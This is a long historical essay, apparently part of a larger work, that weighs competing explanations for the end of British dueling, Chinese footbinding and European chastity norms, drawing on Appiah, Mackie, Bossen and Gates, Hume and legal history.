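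### Ridicule and the lower orders

On Appiah's account, dueling marked a man as a gentleman, so it lost its value when other people took it up. Merchants, lawyers and doctors began to duel in the early nineteenth century, and the aristocrats who looked down on them no longer wanted to. Meanwhile, more people could read, and they laughed at accounts of aristocratic duels in the popular press. "It was the increasing vulgarity of the duel," Appiah writes, "that finally made its wickedness perspicuous." Goldblatt notes that Appiah borrows the idea from Oscar Wilde, who said war would keep its fascination as long as people thought it wicked and lose its popularity once they thought it vulgar.

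If this is right, dueling should have spread among the middle classes before it collapsed, and aristocrats should have complained about middle-class duelists. They seem to have done so, since *Dueling, Conflicting Masculinities, and the Victorian Gentleman* (2017) repeats a nineteenth-century claim that the aristocracy had abandoned the duel to "ridicule and shopboys".

There is less evidence of dueling among the shopboys. *Killing with Courtesy* (2008), a study of English duelists between 1785 and 1845, found firm evidence of only seven duels involving lawyers from 1800 to 1840, compared with five from 1790 to 1794 alone. The index to a newspaper in Hull, a busy port, lists no duels from 1794 to 1825 and one abortive attempt in the next two decades. The nearest duel reported in a sample of Manchester newspapers was in Liverpool, between two militia officers. Two merchants did meet for a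 duel on Hampstead Heath in 1822. Newspapers will have missed some duels, since the participants had reason to keep quiet, but these counts don't suggest that businessmen were dueling in large numbers.

Appiah could reply that gentlemen only had to believe that their inferiors were dueling. They did hear jokes about it. In 1786 The Times reported that two tailors had gone to Hyde Park to fight over a woman, and it printed exactly the same story in 1791. An 1816 comedy featured a duel between a tailor and an Irish laborer. But gentlemen heard these jokes for about fifty years before they stopped dueling. Appiah holds that the moral arguments can't explain the end of dueling because they were so old, and the same reasoning counts against the jokes. He has to explain why ridicule began to hurt when it did, and he relies on the aristocracy's loss of power, especially around the Reform Act of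 1832.

### Law and the army

Under English common law, killing a man in a duel was murder, but courts were often lenient. In 1822 James Stuart killed Sir Alexander Boswell in a duel in Scotland, and a court in Edinburgh acquitted him, although some other duelists fared worse. The Victorian Web attributes the decline of dueling more to public pressure than to legal action. Secrist, in *Coffee and Pistols for Two*, finds that officers in the East India Company's armies in India also frequently escaped military justice for dueling, yet changing sentiment had effectively ended the practice there by 1851.

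The British army had more influence on dueling than the courts did, because many duelists were officers and the army could end their careers. For a long time, though, officers had more reason to fear avoiding a duel than fighting one. In 1785 a Captain Bulkley asked for a court of inquiry into another officer's offensive behavior, and his fellow officers refused to speak to him until he had fought the man.

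In 1843 Colonel David Fawcett died after a duel with his brother-in-law, which caused a public outcry. Hardinge, who had demanded the word "apology" at Battersea Fields, was secretary at war the following year when the government changed the Articles of War, the army's disciplinary code. The government made officers who dueled liable to dismissal and told them that honorable men apologize when they have given offense and accept apologies when they have received it.

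These rules may not have been decisive, because dueling may already have been rare when they were introduced in 1844. Newspapers were claiming that year that the "race of duelists" was extinct, although the last fatal duel between Englishmen took place in 1845. *Killing with Courtesy* quotes figures showing that shootings made up 17 percent of homicides in Kent in the 1830s and only 2 percent in the 1840s. The figures include every kind of fatal shooting, so they do not show how many duels there were, or whether the decline came before or after the new rules. The rules also did not persuade every officer. In 1862 a court-martial heard that a colonel had tried to bully a Captain Robertson out of his regiment for not having fought a duel.

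### The middle class and the churches

In a 1980 article that *Killing with Courtesy* quotes, the historian Donna Andrew argues that a new commercial class rejected the aristocratic idea of a gentleman and was able to "substitute its own definition of the term". Appiah, by contrast, argues that ambitious middle-class men damaged the duel by imitating it. Andrew's view fits the counts from Hull and Manchester better, because it implies that middle-class people would condemn dueling and seldom do it.

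Her account also needs to explain why an earl would care what a cotton merchant thought of him. He might have ignored the merchant's opinion in 1780, but by the 1840s the merchant could vote, sit in Parliament and buy a newspaper that named the earl. The two accounts may both be partly true. *Dueling, Conflicting Masculinities, and the Victorian Gentleman* argues that men who followed the aristocratic code worked alongside middle-class campaigners. An aristocrat could help to end dueling because he feared it would make other men his equals, while a campaigner opposed it because it put aristocrats above the law.

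Religious criticism alone did not stop even devout men from dueling. Lord Selborne, who had tutored in Winchilsea's house as a young man, remembered him as religious, and Winchilsea had risked his life in a quarrel about protecting the Protestant faith. Religious campaigners may have had more success once they belonged to a movement with wider support. According to *Analysing honour* (Harvey, 2011), Wellington eventually joined an anti-dueling society.

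### The duel as a test

In *The Duel of Honor*, the economists Allen and Reed (2006) propose that dueling was a way of screening people for social capital, meaning roughly the relationships and standing that a man had built up and that gave others grounds to trust him. Politics depended on this kind of trust, but nobody could see social capital directly. A man who had spent years earning a place in society had a lot to lose by refusing a challenge, while a man who had put little into it had less to lose by refusing and leaving. Willingness to fight therefore helped others tell the two apart.

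This would explain why gentlemen could fight over trifles, which were only occasions for the test, and why they needed seconds to witness it. They also wouldn't need to kill anyone as long as the risk was real. Winchilsea, for example, passed the test without trying to hit his opponent. This also fits Allen and Reed's observation that duels became less lethal over time.

The theory predicts that dueling would fade when politics relied less on personal trust, or when the test stopped separating the right people from the wrong ones. Timing is a problem for the first prediction, because Britain did not open most of its civil service to competitive examinations until 1870, and wealthy men could buy army commissions until 1871, well after dueling had ended at home. The second is close to Appiah's idea, since gentlemen would learn little about one another from a test that any shopkeeper could pass.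 It also has the same problem as his idea, which is that few shopkeepers seem to have fought duels.

### Objections to Appiah

The reviewer in The New York Review of Books, a historian of slavery, accepts that changes in social class weakened the old code but doesn't see why this makes moral argument irrelevant. He thinks the traditional arguments against dueling gained practical force when public opinion changed. This is a good objection, because an argument that has failed for two centuries can still be part of the explanation if it finally persuades people who have the power to act on it. The reviewer also complains that Appiah says nothing about the origin of the new kind of honor that would have let Wellington ignore Winchilsea.

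Harvey, writing in a socialist journal, goes further and argues that social revolutions caused the moral ones. He points out that the seventeenth-century campaigns against dueling were part of an effort to bring the nobility under royal control. Goldblatt likewise thinks that shifts in class power drive the changes Appiah describes. But losing power doesn't by itself make aristocrats stop dueling. To explain why it did in this case, Harvey would probably have to mention that they cared how they looked to one another and to everyone else.

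The political theorist Sharon Krause (2011) objects in *The Honor Code by Kwame Anthony Appiah* that honor requires more than a concern for reputation. She thinks a person of honor wants the respect of others but also wants to live up to a code, and would lose her self-respect if she failed. Appiah agrees in principle, but Krause finds that his examples often show only a concern for reputation. Her examples are footbinding and the slave trade, but the objection seems at least as strong for dueling. An aristocrat who stopped dueling because tailors did it was worried about his reputation. To show that honor ended the practice, Appiah needs evidence that gentlemen came to think dueling was unworthy of them even if nobody laughed at it. The army's new articles appealed to men of this kind, but we can't tell from them how many there were.

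Demetriou doubts that honor is specially important to moral change. He suggests that someone could write a book like Appiah's about religion, with chapters on religious opposition to free speech and gay marriage, and argue that moral revolutions have to wait until religious feeling changes. He also thinks Appiah conflates honor as status with honor as an ethic that has its own principles, such as that opponents should be equals and fight fairly. If such an ethic exists, people can come to understand it better, and some reforms may come from thinking harder about what honor requires. Enlightenment critics of dueling tried this when they argued that refusing a challenge takes more courage than accepting one.

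Finally, Demetriou objects to the claim that honor isn't a moral value. He argues that duelists risked death, exile and God's anger for honor, so they must have thought it was among their most binding obligations. If he is right, a Christian gentleman who accepted a challenge was choosing between two moral demands. The end of dueling would then be a change in people's moral opinions, which would make it harder for Appiah to contrast honor with morality as causes of that change.

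### What gentlemen gave up

None of these accounts includes a discovery that refuted the gentleman's concept of honor. Some gentlemen may have mistaken a duel for evidence of who was right, but the men at Battersea Fields did not. Winchilsea wrote in his sealed letter that he still had no grounds for thinking his accusation was incorrect, and surviving Wellington's shot gave him none. The code also did not depend on the belief that every man who refused a challenge was a coward. Critics had denied this for generations, and a brave man could still lose his standing by refusing.

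Gentlemen gave up a rule that was hard for any one of them to give up alone. The Duke of Newcastle, a friend of Winchilsea's, wrote that nothing could have been more distasteful to him than acting as a second, and that he was relieved to have been out of town. Falmouth was in town and acted as Winchilsea's second. A man in their position could disapprove of dueling and still be afraid to refuse to take part. Once most gentlemen refused, a refusal no longer set anyone apart, which may be why the practice ended fairly quickly after surviving so much criticism.

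Many of them kept the concept of honor without the rule. *Dueling, Conflicting Masculinities, and the Victorian Gentleman* quotes the historian John Tosh, who describes a change from "an externally validated honor" to an inner "character". That would be a move from standing toward integrity, but the article shows it was far from complete by the 1860s. In February 1862 Sir Robert Peel, the chief secretary for Ireland and son of the former prime minister, implied in the House of Commons that an Irish member named Daniel O'Donaghue was a traitor. O'Donaghue sent a friend with a challenge. The prime minister, Lord Palmerston, intercepted it and lectured the friend on the rules of debate. The Times mocked O'Donaghue as a savage, but other papers blamed Peel for his rudeness. A joke went around the London clubs that, whatever happened to the government, Peel would not "go out", which could mean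 either leaving office or fighting a duel. The joke is only funny to people who still find it slightly shameful for a man to refuse to fight.

Britons also respected the code in countries where people still followed it. In 1853 Lord Howden, the British ambassador in Madrid, acted as a second in a duel between his French and American counterparts, and few people in Britain objected. Their reaction is easier to explain if the old rule lapsed in Britain because gentlemen there stopped enforcing it on one another than if they had come to think it had always been a mistake.

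One concept, "satisfaction", did go out of use with the duel. When Wellington asked for satisfaction, he wanted Winchilsea to face his pistol, and both men believed that this would make up for the insult. Winchilsea said in his apology that he had given "the usual satisfaction", and by the dueling code he had. Many years later, Selborne called it a "strange kind of satisfaction", contrary to both law and religion. He understood what the two men had meant by it, but by then an Englishman could no longer give or receive this kind of satisfaction in his own country, much as nobody could be a villein after villeinage had ended.

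## How footbinding ended in China

Footbinding, another of Appiah's moral revolutions, lasted about a thousand years in China and then ended in many places within a generation. Like dueling, it was a practice rather than a concept, so it could be cruel or pointless but not false. But a mother's reasons for binding her daughter's feet did involve concepts. She might think that respectable families bound their girls' feet, or that a woman who could barely walk would be chaste. If mothers stopped because they no longer judged women in these terms, the practice ended through concept loss, but if they stopped for some other reason, they may have kept the concepts.

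### What bound feet stood for

A girl was usually between five and eight when her mother bent her four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole toward the heel and wrapped the foot in tight cloth. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Gerry Mackie, 1996) describes the first six to ten years as extremely painful. The binding produced a pointed foot about four inches long. Many villagers used a milder binding that folded the toes but did not break the arch, so a woman could later unbind her feet.

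The first clear record of footbinding is an eleventh-century poem about a dancer at the imperial court. Upper-class families copied the court, other families copied them, and by 1835 between 50 and 80 percent of Chinese women had bound feet, depending on the place. The early history is uncertain. *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), by the anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, points out that official histories avoided the subject until the nineteenth century and that scholars left only scattered notes mixing fact with legend.

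Families usually said that a daughter needed bound feet to make a proper marriage. Some writers added that the purpose was to keep women at home and faithful, and Mackie thinks footbinding began that way. An emperor who kept thousands of women wanted to be sure that their children were his. Families who hoped to place a daughter in the palace or a noble house competed to show how well they guarded their girls. Small feet then served as a sign of chastity, which a suitor could not observe directly.

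Bound feet were also a matter of ordinary decency. *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012), which draws on interviews with elderly village women, records a story from Jiangxi and Hubei that a wife's unbound feet would stick up in bed like a tombstone. In Yunnan, one woman recalled that only brides with bound feet could ride to their weddings in a sedan chair.

### Kang Youwei and the honor of the nation

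Moral objections to footbinding were old but had little effect. China's Manchu rulers tried and failed to abolish it in 1665 and 1847. Influential scholars condemned it throughout the nineteenth century, but families kept binding their daughters' feet.

According to Appiah, reform came when the literati, the scholars who governed China after passing competitive examinations, began to see footbinding as a national disgrace. After Japan defeated China in 1895, many literati concluded that China had to learn from the West. In 1898 one of them, Kang Youwei, urged the emperor to ban footbinding. "There is nothing which makes us objects of ridicule so much as footbinding," he wrote, in a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books. He also argued that Europeans and Americans were strong because their mothers did not bind their feet. Children don't inherit the effects of footbinding, but his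 point about ridicule did not depend on this argument.

According to *Economic correlates of footbinding* (2018), the emperor issued a ban, but the government soon withdrew it and did not restore it until 1905. The new republic issued its own ban in 1912.

Kang argued against footbinding without asking anyone to care less about honor. Families bound their daughters' feet to keep their standing among other Chinese families, and he argued that the practice shamed the whole country in front of foreigners. The honor world of the literati had grown to include people who found footbinding grotesque. Once high-ranking families stopped, lower-ranking ones copied them, as they had once copied the binding. On this account, reformers redirected honor from the family to the nation, so footbinding could end without anyone losing the concept of honor.

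The reviewer in The New York Review of Books thinks that Kang's arguments about offspring and competition between nations were new and important. If so, Appiah's claim that new arguments played no part is harder to maintain. Krause's objection about reputation fits Kang well, since Kang wrote about ridicule. National honor is an odd motive to attribute to a village mother who had never met a foreigner. She may have heard that educated families in the city had stopped binding, but she still had to find her daughter a husband nearby.

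### Why no family could stop alone

Mackie's theory starts with that mother's problem. He treats footbinding as a convention, like driving on one side of the road. In Pakistan, where people drive on the left, a religious party once decreed that the pious must drive on the right. It withdrew the decree within two weeks, after several serious accidents. Even people who sincerely preferred the right could not drive there safely while others kept to the left. Similarly, parents who thought footbinding was useless could still feel obliged to do it because other families expected it of a bride.

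As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 101 families marry their children to one another. If all the others bind their daughters' feet, a family that binds scores 0, while a family that doesn't scores −20, because its daughter has healthy feet but may never marry. Each time another family stops binding, the value of natural feet rises by one point, because that family will also accept an unbound bride for its son. The value of binding rises by half a point, because a girl with bound feet has fewer rivals for the families that still want a bound bride.

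| Other families that have stopped | Value of natural feet | Value of binding | Value of binding after a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 0 | −10 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 100 | 80 | 50 | 40 |

A family that stops footbinding alone loses 20 points, so none does. But if all the families stopped, each would have 80 points instead of 0, and none would want to go back. If 31 families agree to stop together, each has 30 partners and scores 10 instead of 0. Any group of more than 21 families would gain in this way.

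A member could do better still by cheating, since a family that binds while the other 30 keep their word scores 15. Mackie writes that the temptation to cheat disappears as soon as the group is large enough to benefit, but in a model like his it lasts until the tipping point, which is 40 other families in this example. Below that point, members need another reason to keep their word. Mackie writes that they pledged in public, and that a family damaged its honor if it broke its pledge.

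The last column of the table shows what happens if a campaign persuades people that binding is 10 points worse than they had thought. The tipping point falls from 40 to 20, and the 31 families are already past it. A family outside the group now does better by joining, and each family that joins makes giving up binding more attractive to the rest.

Reformers in China used pledges and campaigns against footbinding. Missionaries founded the first society against it in 1874 for their converts, and took the idea of a pledge from Americans who had sworn off alcohol. Members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons mattered as much, because it gave girls with unbound feet someone to marry. In 1895, by Mackie's dating, Western women organized the Natural Foot Society in Shanghai to reach the non-Christian elite. Chinese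 reformers set up their own society there in 1897, which eventually had 300,000 members. In their campaigns, the societies explained the harm that binding did and told people that no other country did it.

Mackie argues that modernization alone did not end footbinding in China. The missionary Justus Doolittle wrote in 1865 that only poverty stopped the families who did not bind their daughters' feet from doing so, so growing wealth should have made the custom more common. Parents in Chinese cities also continued to arrange many of their children's marriages for decades after footbinding ended there.

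### The figures from Tinghsien

The best-known figures on the speed of the change come from Tinghsien, a conservative rural area about 125 miles south of Beijing, which the sociologist Sidney Gamble described in 1943. As Mackie reports them, 99 percent of the population had bound feet in 1889, 94 percent in 1899 and none in 1919. These make better sense as figures for women born around those dates. They can't be percentages of all the women living there in those years, because many women with bound feet in 1899 would still have been alive, and disabled, in 1919. Big Think's *How to Change Society* quotes an article that presents the figures by date of birth, saying that 99 percent of women born before 1890 had bound feet and no woman born after 1919 did.

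Mothers usually began binding a girl's feet when she was about six, so some in Tinghsien may have gone on doing it until about 1925. Most of the decline would then fall in the twenty years after 1905. That is fast for such an old custom, but long enough for more than one cause to have contributed.

Other evidence suggests that footbinding ended more slowly. In 1997 researchers from the University of California, San Francisco, published a study of 193 elderly women in Beijing. They found that binding had deformed the feet of 38 percent of those aged 80 or older and 18 percent of those in their seventies, who were born between about 1918 and 1927, according to a copy of the findings from the Museum of the City of San Francisco. Some of these women may have grown up outside Beijing.

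### Girls' handwork

In 2008 an eighty-year-old woman in Shaanxi, whom Bossen and Gates call Lovely Flower, told them how her mother had bound her feet when she was seven, in a field of flowering buckwheat. Her mother said nobody would want a girl with such big feet, then made her walk home, sat her down and set her to spinning thread. Lovely Flower also spun for other people, who paid her in money or steamed bread.

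Bossen and Gates think girls' spinning explains footbinding better than the remark about marriage does. Village girls produced much of China's cloth and thread, and a girl who could not run about outside was easier to keep at the wheel. Gates describes footbinding as a form of labor discipline. Factories then began producing thread so cheaply that in some markets raw cotton sold for more than the thread a girl could spin from it, and families had much less to gain by keeping her at the wheel. Melissa Brown, an anthropologist who worked with them, told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that rural footbinding ended when a road or railroad brought in cheap factory goods, not because of social pressure.

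In the early 1990s Gates surveyed 4,973 elderly women in ten counties of Sichuan, and between 2006 and 2011 researchers surveyed another 2,710 in twenty counties of eleven other inland provinces. *Economic correlates of footbinding* analyzes both groups, controlling for each woman's county, birth year and family wealth. Girls who made goods for sale or exchange were 1.24 times as likely to have had bound feet as other girls in the eleven provinces, and 1.05 times as likely in Sichuan. Having heard of a ban on footbinding made no difference to whether a girl's feet were bound.

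These effects are modest. When the researchers checked their results by repeatedly resampling the data, the link between footbinding and paid handwork held up in Sichuan but became uncertain in the eleven provinces. In those provinces, whether a girl's mother had bound feet was a better predictor than handwork of whether the girl did, which we would also expect if families were simply following custom.

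The surveys have other limits. The women were nearly all inland villagers, and fewer than 4 percent came from families in which both father and daughter had some education. They described their childhoods many decades later, when the mothers who had made the decisions were dead. A mother could have known about a ban without telling her daughter. In a review of *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, Jiao argues that the book compares footbinding with handwork but leaves out marriage, so it can't show whether handwork or marriage mattered more. Jiao also asks why some mothers bound girls of four or fifteen if the purpose was to start them working.

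*Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* examines marriage among 7,314 women from the same research. About 31 percent married into a wealthier household and 22 percent into a poorer one. Women with bound feet had a clear advantage only in Sichuan. Almost all the women in the surveys married, although only 66 percent of those who had married by 1949 had ever had bound feet. So the claim that nobody would marry a girl with big feet was false, at least in these villages by then.

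This counts against Mackie less than it seems. In his model, binding gives a girl no advantage when all the others have bound feet too, and the penalty for not binding disappears once enough families have stopped. Many of these women grew up as families were stopping. There were also 15 to 20 percent more marriageable men than women in China, so men's families could not be very particular about brides.

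### Timing and region

If Appiah is right, footbinding should have ended first among educated families who knew what foreigners thought of it, and then among families who looked up to them. Mackie's model implies that families who intermarried should have stopped at about the same time, starting where people had made pledges. If Bossen and Gates are right, footbinding should have ended as cheap thread arrived by railroad and river, whatever people had heard about China's reputation.

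The upper classes in the larger cities were among the first to stop footbinding, between about 1900 and 1911. This fits all three accounts, because the coastal cities had reformers, pledge societies and the new textile mills.

The inland counties are more informative because they gave up footbinding at very different times. In most of the northern counties surveyed, the share of girls with bound feet fell to half or less among those born between 1930 and 1934. In Luliang, a county in Yunnan, it was still above 80 percent among those born between 1940 and 1944, three decades after the republic banned the practice. A sense of national disgrace can't easily explain this gap. Mackie can say that families in Luliang had not yet reached their tipping point, but he then has to explain what pushed other counties past theirs, and he acknowledges that women in Gates's survey almost never remembered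 any campaign. Differences in transport and in the work available to girls explain the variation better. Jiao notes that Bossen and Gates reached the same conclusion about Ding County, the modern name for Tinghsien, even though historians know it for its experiments in mass education.

The end of footbinding in Taiwan is harder to attribute to a drop in the value of girls' spinning, because many grown women there must have unbound their feet. *What led to the demise of foot binding* reports that the share of adult women in Taiwan with bound feet fell from 68 percent in 1905 to 11 percent in 1920. The Japanese colonial government and local elites had been campaigning against footbinding since 1895. In a review of *Footbinding as Fashion*, the historian Dorothy Ko (2020) allows that handwork may not be the best explanation for Taiwan, though it may still be right for Sichuan and Yunnan.

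Mackie regards Gates's findings as a complement to his own, and the two are easy to combine in the example of the 101 families. A railroad that makes a daughter's spinning worthless lowers the value of binding, just as a campaign does. Without a pledge group, that value would have to fall by more than 20 points before the first family stopped, but a collapse in the price of thread might lower it that much. The convention would then explain why the rest followed quickly and why footbinding never came back.

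Fan and Wu (2023), in *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*, also use both marriage and labor to explain footbinding. They find that it spread where men had more chances to rise in society, which gave women more reason to compete for husbands, and that it was less common where families had more to lose by giving up women's labor. Fan and Wu therefore see binding as reducing the work a woman did for her family, whereas Bossen and Gates think it helped the family get more work from a girl. Both could be right if binding reduced work in the fields but increased work at the spinning wheel.

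### Losing a concept without reflecting on it

If Bossen and Gates are largely right about the villages, millions of families gave up footbinding without deciding that it was wrong or that it disgraced China. Nor did they stop because they had found out that girls with natural feet could marry, although in fact they could. *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* reports that some mothers still told their daughters to keep their feet bound when there was no longer any spinning for them to do.

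A moral concept could fade in a similar way. Girls learned what a decent daughter was partly from what their mothers told them at the spinning wheel about why they had to stay there. Once there was no reason to keep a girl at the wheel, her mother had fewer occasions to explain this. The concept could then be lost by elimination, with families drifting away from it, as Williams put it, without anyone having considered whether it was a good one.

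The surveys don't show that this happened to chastity or family honor. The researchers mostly asked about feet, work and property, and some of the answers suggest that older ideas of a good family outlasted footbinding. One woman, whom they call Ms. Wang, was born in Hubei in 1926 and lost her mother when she was six or seven. Her uncle bound her feet soon afterward, and she became one of her family's main sources of cash. One hemp sack she wove sold for enough to buy rice for eight people for ten days. Her family kept her at home until she was twenty-four and then married her into a much poorer household. She unbound her feet to work in the fields when the Communists collectivized farming. At eighty-three she still resented the match, and told Brown that her birth family had been better than the one she married into.

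## How chastity lost its hold

Chinese families could point to a daughter's bound feet as a sign that she would be faithful. European families had no such sign, so they watched women and talked about them. Between Roman times and the twentieth century, Europeans changed their minds several times about what chastity was and who needed it, but they kept judging women by it. Then, within a few decades, most people in many places stopped judging women this way.

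### What chastity required

Roman families traced descent through men, and a husband wanted to be sure that his wife's children were his own. In *Čistota jako tradiční ctnost katolické sexuální etiky*, the Czech theologian Opatrný (2025) points out that people could sometimes prove a wife unfaithful but could never prove her faithful. Romans therefore judged her by how she walked, dressed, talked and ate. Seneca the Elder, a writer on oratory, advised a respectable woman to keep her eyes on the ground and, if she had to return a greeting, to risk seeming rude rather than forward.

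The Romans called this quality *pudicitia*, from their word for shame. The related word *castitas*, from which English gets "chastity", referred more to being pure enough to take part in religious rites. A free man could have *pudicitia* too, but it mainly required him to take the active part in sex, and he could keep it while sleeping with women who were not under another man's protection. Romans did not expect slaves to have it.

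Christian writers applied the demand for chastity to men. Augustine, a bishop in North Africa around the year 400, told husbands who thought themselves superior to their wives to prove it by setting an example of chastity. He also held that a married couple offended against chastity if they had sex for any purpose other than having a child, or at a time when the wife couldn't conceive. He ranked the chastity of virgins highest, then that of widows, then that of married people. He believed chastity was a gift from God that required faith, and concluded that pagans had never really had it.

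Augustine placed chastity entirely in the will. For the Romans, *castitas* was partly a condition of the body, so they could think that rape had taken something from Lucretia even though she was innocent. Augustine asked why people praised her if she had committed adultery, and why she had to die if she was chaste. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas classed chastity as a kind of temperance, the virtue of moderating bodily pleasures.

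Christian teaching required chastity of both sexes, but in practice people were much harder on women. From 1857 an English husband could divorce his wife for adultery alone, but until 1923 a wife had to show that her husband had also committed another wrong, such as desertion or cruelty.

The German historian Ute Frevert, in *Emotions in History* (2011), connects this difference with honor. A man could defend his own honor, with a pistol if necessary, but a woman who had lost hers by being unchaste could do very little to get it back. Her father, brother or husband might fight over it. Frevert's later article *Honour and / or / as Passion* (2014) quotes a 1936 German court ruling that a man who slept with a married woman injured her husband's honor even if she had consented.

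### Hume's explanation

The Scottish philosopher David Hume tried to explain the difference in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He had already argued that justice is an artificial virtue, one that depends on conventions people have adopted because they are useful. Mattey explains in *Notes on Hume's Treatise* that Hume expected some readers to doubt that the interests of society could account for such widespread approval and blame, so he turned to chastity to persuade them.

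Hume argues that human children are helpless for years, so their parents need to stay together to bring them up. A man will put up with the work and expense only if he believes that the children are his, and he, unlike the mother, can easily be mistaken about this. Hume says that the "vast difference" between the duties of the two sexes comes from this "trivial and anatomical observation".

Society therefore has to give husbands some assurance. The law can't provide enough, because courts require proof and adultery usually happens in private. But neighbors can ruin a woman's reputation over a rumor. Hume concludes that people have to attach more shame to a wife's infidelity than its injustice alone deserves, and praise chastity in proportion.

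Even this isn't enough, because a woman may think that nobody will find out. She also needs to feel some dread beforehand, which Hume calls modesty, so that she avoids any talk, gesture or familiarity that might lead to sex.

Hume admits that a philosopher reasoning in his study would think it hopeless to make people condemn and dread adultery. The strong temptation makes it more excusable than most injustices, and people are naturally drawn to it. But people managed it without a plan. Men with an interest in women's fidelity condemned infidelity, men with no such interest were "carried along with the stream", and parents taught girls to be modest before they were old enough to question it.

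Hume adds that once people have a general rule, they apply it beyond the cases that gave rise to it. Debauched bachelors are shocked by lewd women, though they have no wives to worry about, and people expect modesty from women too old to have children. They don't extend the rule in full to men, because the difference between the sexes is obvious, whereas women age gradually. Hume thinks men have some duty to be chaste, but a weaker one, because society has less interest in it. He compares it to the duty of princes to keep treaties, which he thinks is weaker than the duty of private people to keep promises.

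### Whether the explanation supports the concept

Hume meant to show that people had good reason to value chastity, and he may have succeeded for some women in some circumstances. If fathers would have abandoned children they suspected were not theirs, a rule of chastity protected children by reassuring their fathers. But someone who accepts this explanation should care less about chastity wherever fathers can be sure that children are theirs, or wherever children can manage without a father's support.

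Hume's own examples show that people cared about chastity even when his reason for it didn't apply. Shaming a widow of seventy for taking a lover did not reassure any father that his children were his own. A defender of Hume's explanation could say that simple rules work best, because neighbors would otherwise have had to argue about which women could still conceive. This is reasonable for a woman of forty-five but not for one of seventy.

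The explanation is also awkward to teach. A girl who learns that adults exaggerated how bad infidelity was to keep husbands at home may reasonably decide to feel less ashamed of it. People are more likely to keep valuing justice after hearing this sort of explanation, because nearly everyone gains from secure property, whereas women bore most of the burden of chastity. When Hume asks what restraint "we" should impose on women, he doesn't seem to include them.

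Hume's explanation is also uncertain. The historian Keith Thomas argued in 1959 that the double standard came from the idea that men own women, and that a woman loses value if another man has slept with her. This would explain why a groom cared about a lover his bride had given up years before, even though the past affair had no bearing on who would father her children. Frevert quotes an English case of 1707 that describes adultery as "the highest invasion of property". Hume could answer that men thought of wives as property because they were anxious about heirs.

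The Nayar of Kerala, in southwest India, provide a test of Hume's theory because fathers mattered less in their society. Children traditionally belonged to their mother's family, and her brothers helped to bring them up. A Nayar woman could have several visiting husbands at once, as Hume's theory would predict. But her family could expel her for sleeping with a man of a lower caste, so the rules about women's sexual conduct protected more than paternity.

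Even so, nothing in Hume's explanation suggests that people were wrong about which women were chaste.

### Chastity in the law

Before 1891, an English woman whose neighbor called her a whore could normally sue for slander only if she proved that the insult had caused her a material loss. Losing two or three dinners was enough, according to a peer quoted in Hansard's *HL Deb 29 June 1891*. Lord Macnaghten, who introduced a bill to change this, said that the law took no account of the loss of friends, health or reputation. UK Parliament's *Slander of Women Act 1891* removed the need to prove loss for words that "impute unchastity or adultery to any woman or girl".

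The peers used the concept of chastity to make their own moral judgments. One asked whether it was worse to call a woman unchaste or a thief, and concluded that the two were equally bad. She could lose her job over either charge, and the charge of unchastity could also keep her from finding a husband. Another peer, who was not a lawyer, thought that calling a modest woman unchaste was the greatest wrong anyone could do to her, but that the accusation did little harm to any other kind of woman. He wanted the defendant to be able to show which kind she was. The lord chancellor doubted the bill only because he expected it to encourage lawsuits.

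For centuries, church courts heard women's complaints about sexual insults, because fornication was a spiritual offense. Parliament took those cases away from them in 1855, so the 1891 date doesn't show that people had come to care more about chastity.

The date of the repeal is no better as a measure of when chastity lost its hold, because legislators often leave an obsolete rule alone until they have another reason to revise that part of the law. Parliament repealed the 1891 act in the Defamation Act 2013. *Defamation Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013) say that a woman must now prove loss, as a man always had to, but give no reason for the change. The old rule ended in England and Wales on January 1, 2014, and in Northern Ireland on June 7, 2022, according to the official text of the *Slander of Women Act 1891*. Western Australia, which had copied it in the *Slander of Women Act 1900*,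 repealed it in 2006, but the eight-year gap is not evidence that people there gave up on chastity before the English did. Ireland's parliament enacted the same rule as late as 1961, under the heading *Words imputing unchastity or adultery actionable without special damage*.

Other laws protected only chaste women, so courts had to decide who was chaste. In 1848 New York made it a crime for a man to seduce an unmarried woman "of previous chaste character" by promising to marry her, and many other states passed similar laws. American courts generally took these words to refer to what the woman had done, not what her neighbors thought of her. In many states, a woman who had once had a lover could still count as chaste if she had since reformed. A man on trial for seduction therefore had a strong reason to investigate his accuser's past. Until 1998, Mississippi kept a similar condition in a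 law against sex with teenagers.

Parliament chose a different test in the *Criminal Law Amendment Act 1885*, which made it a crime to procure a woman under twenty-one for sex unless she was a prostitute or "of known immoral character". This test depended on what people knew about her, so a discreet woman kept the law's protection whatever she had done.

### Why people stopped judging by it

Contraception seems the obvious cause, because Hume's explanation of chastity starts with pregnancy. Contraception removed a need for chastity but didn't show that any belief had been false, since a woman in 1740 was right to fear having a child by the wrong man.

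The timing fits this explanation less well. English couples began to have far fewer children in the 1870s, but twenty years later the peers still thought unchastity as serious as theft. The pill reached Britain in 1961, and for several years clinics mostly refused it to unmarried women. During the 1960s, the share of births outside marriage in England and Wales rose from about 5 percent to about 8 percent. Many couples were therefore not waiting for reliable contraception. DNA tests offered fathers the certainty that Hume said they lacked, but scientists developed them only in the 1980s, after chastity had lost much of its hold.

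George Akerlof, Janet Yellen and Michael Katz explain in *An Analysis of Out-of-Wedlock Childbearing in the United States* (1996) how contraception could have changed sexual conduct and still left more children without married parents. Many American women used to sleep with a man only on the understanding that he would marry them if they became pregnant. Once contraception and legal abortion were available, some women no longer needed this promise, and a woman who still insisted on it might lose her boyfriend to one who didn't. Each woman's options depended on what other women did, as with Mackie's families, so she could stop asking for the promise even if she still thought she ought to have it.

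Women's growing independence also made a reputation for chastity less necessary. Pascal Theatre Company's *19th century Acts & Women* notes that an 1834 law made unmarried mothers responsible for their children until the age of sixteen, and that those who couldn't support them had to go into the workhouse. In the 1891 debate, a peer read out an old law report in which the judges said that nothing worse could happen to a young woman than a reputation for unchastity, because her well-being depended on having a good husband. The judges were probably right about most of the young women they knew, but their remark became false as women gained property rights, better jobs and help from the state.

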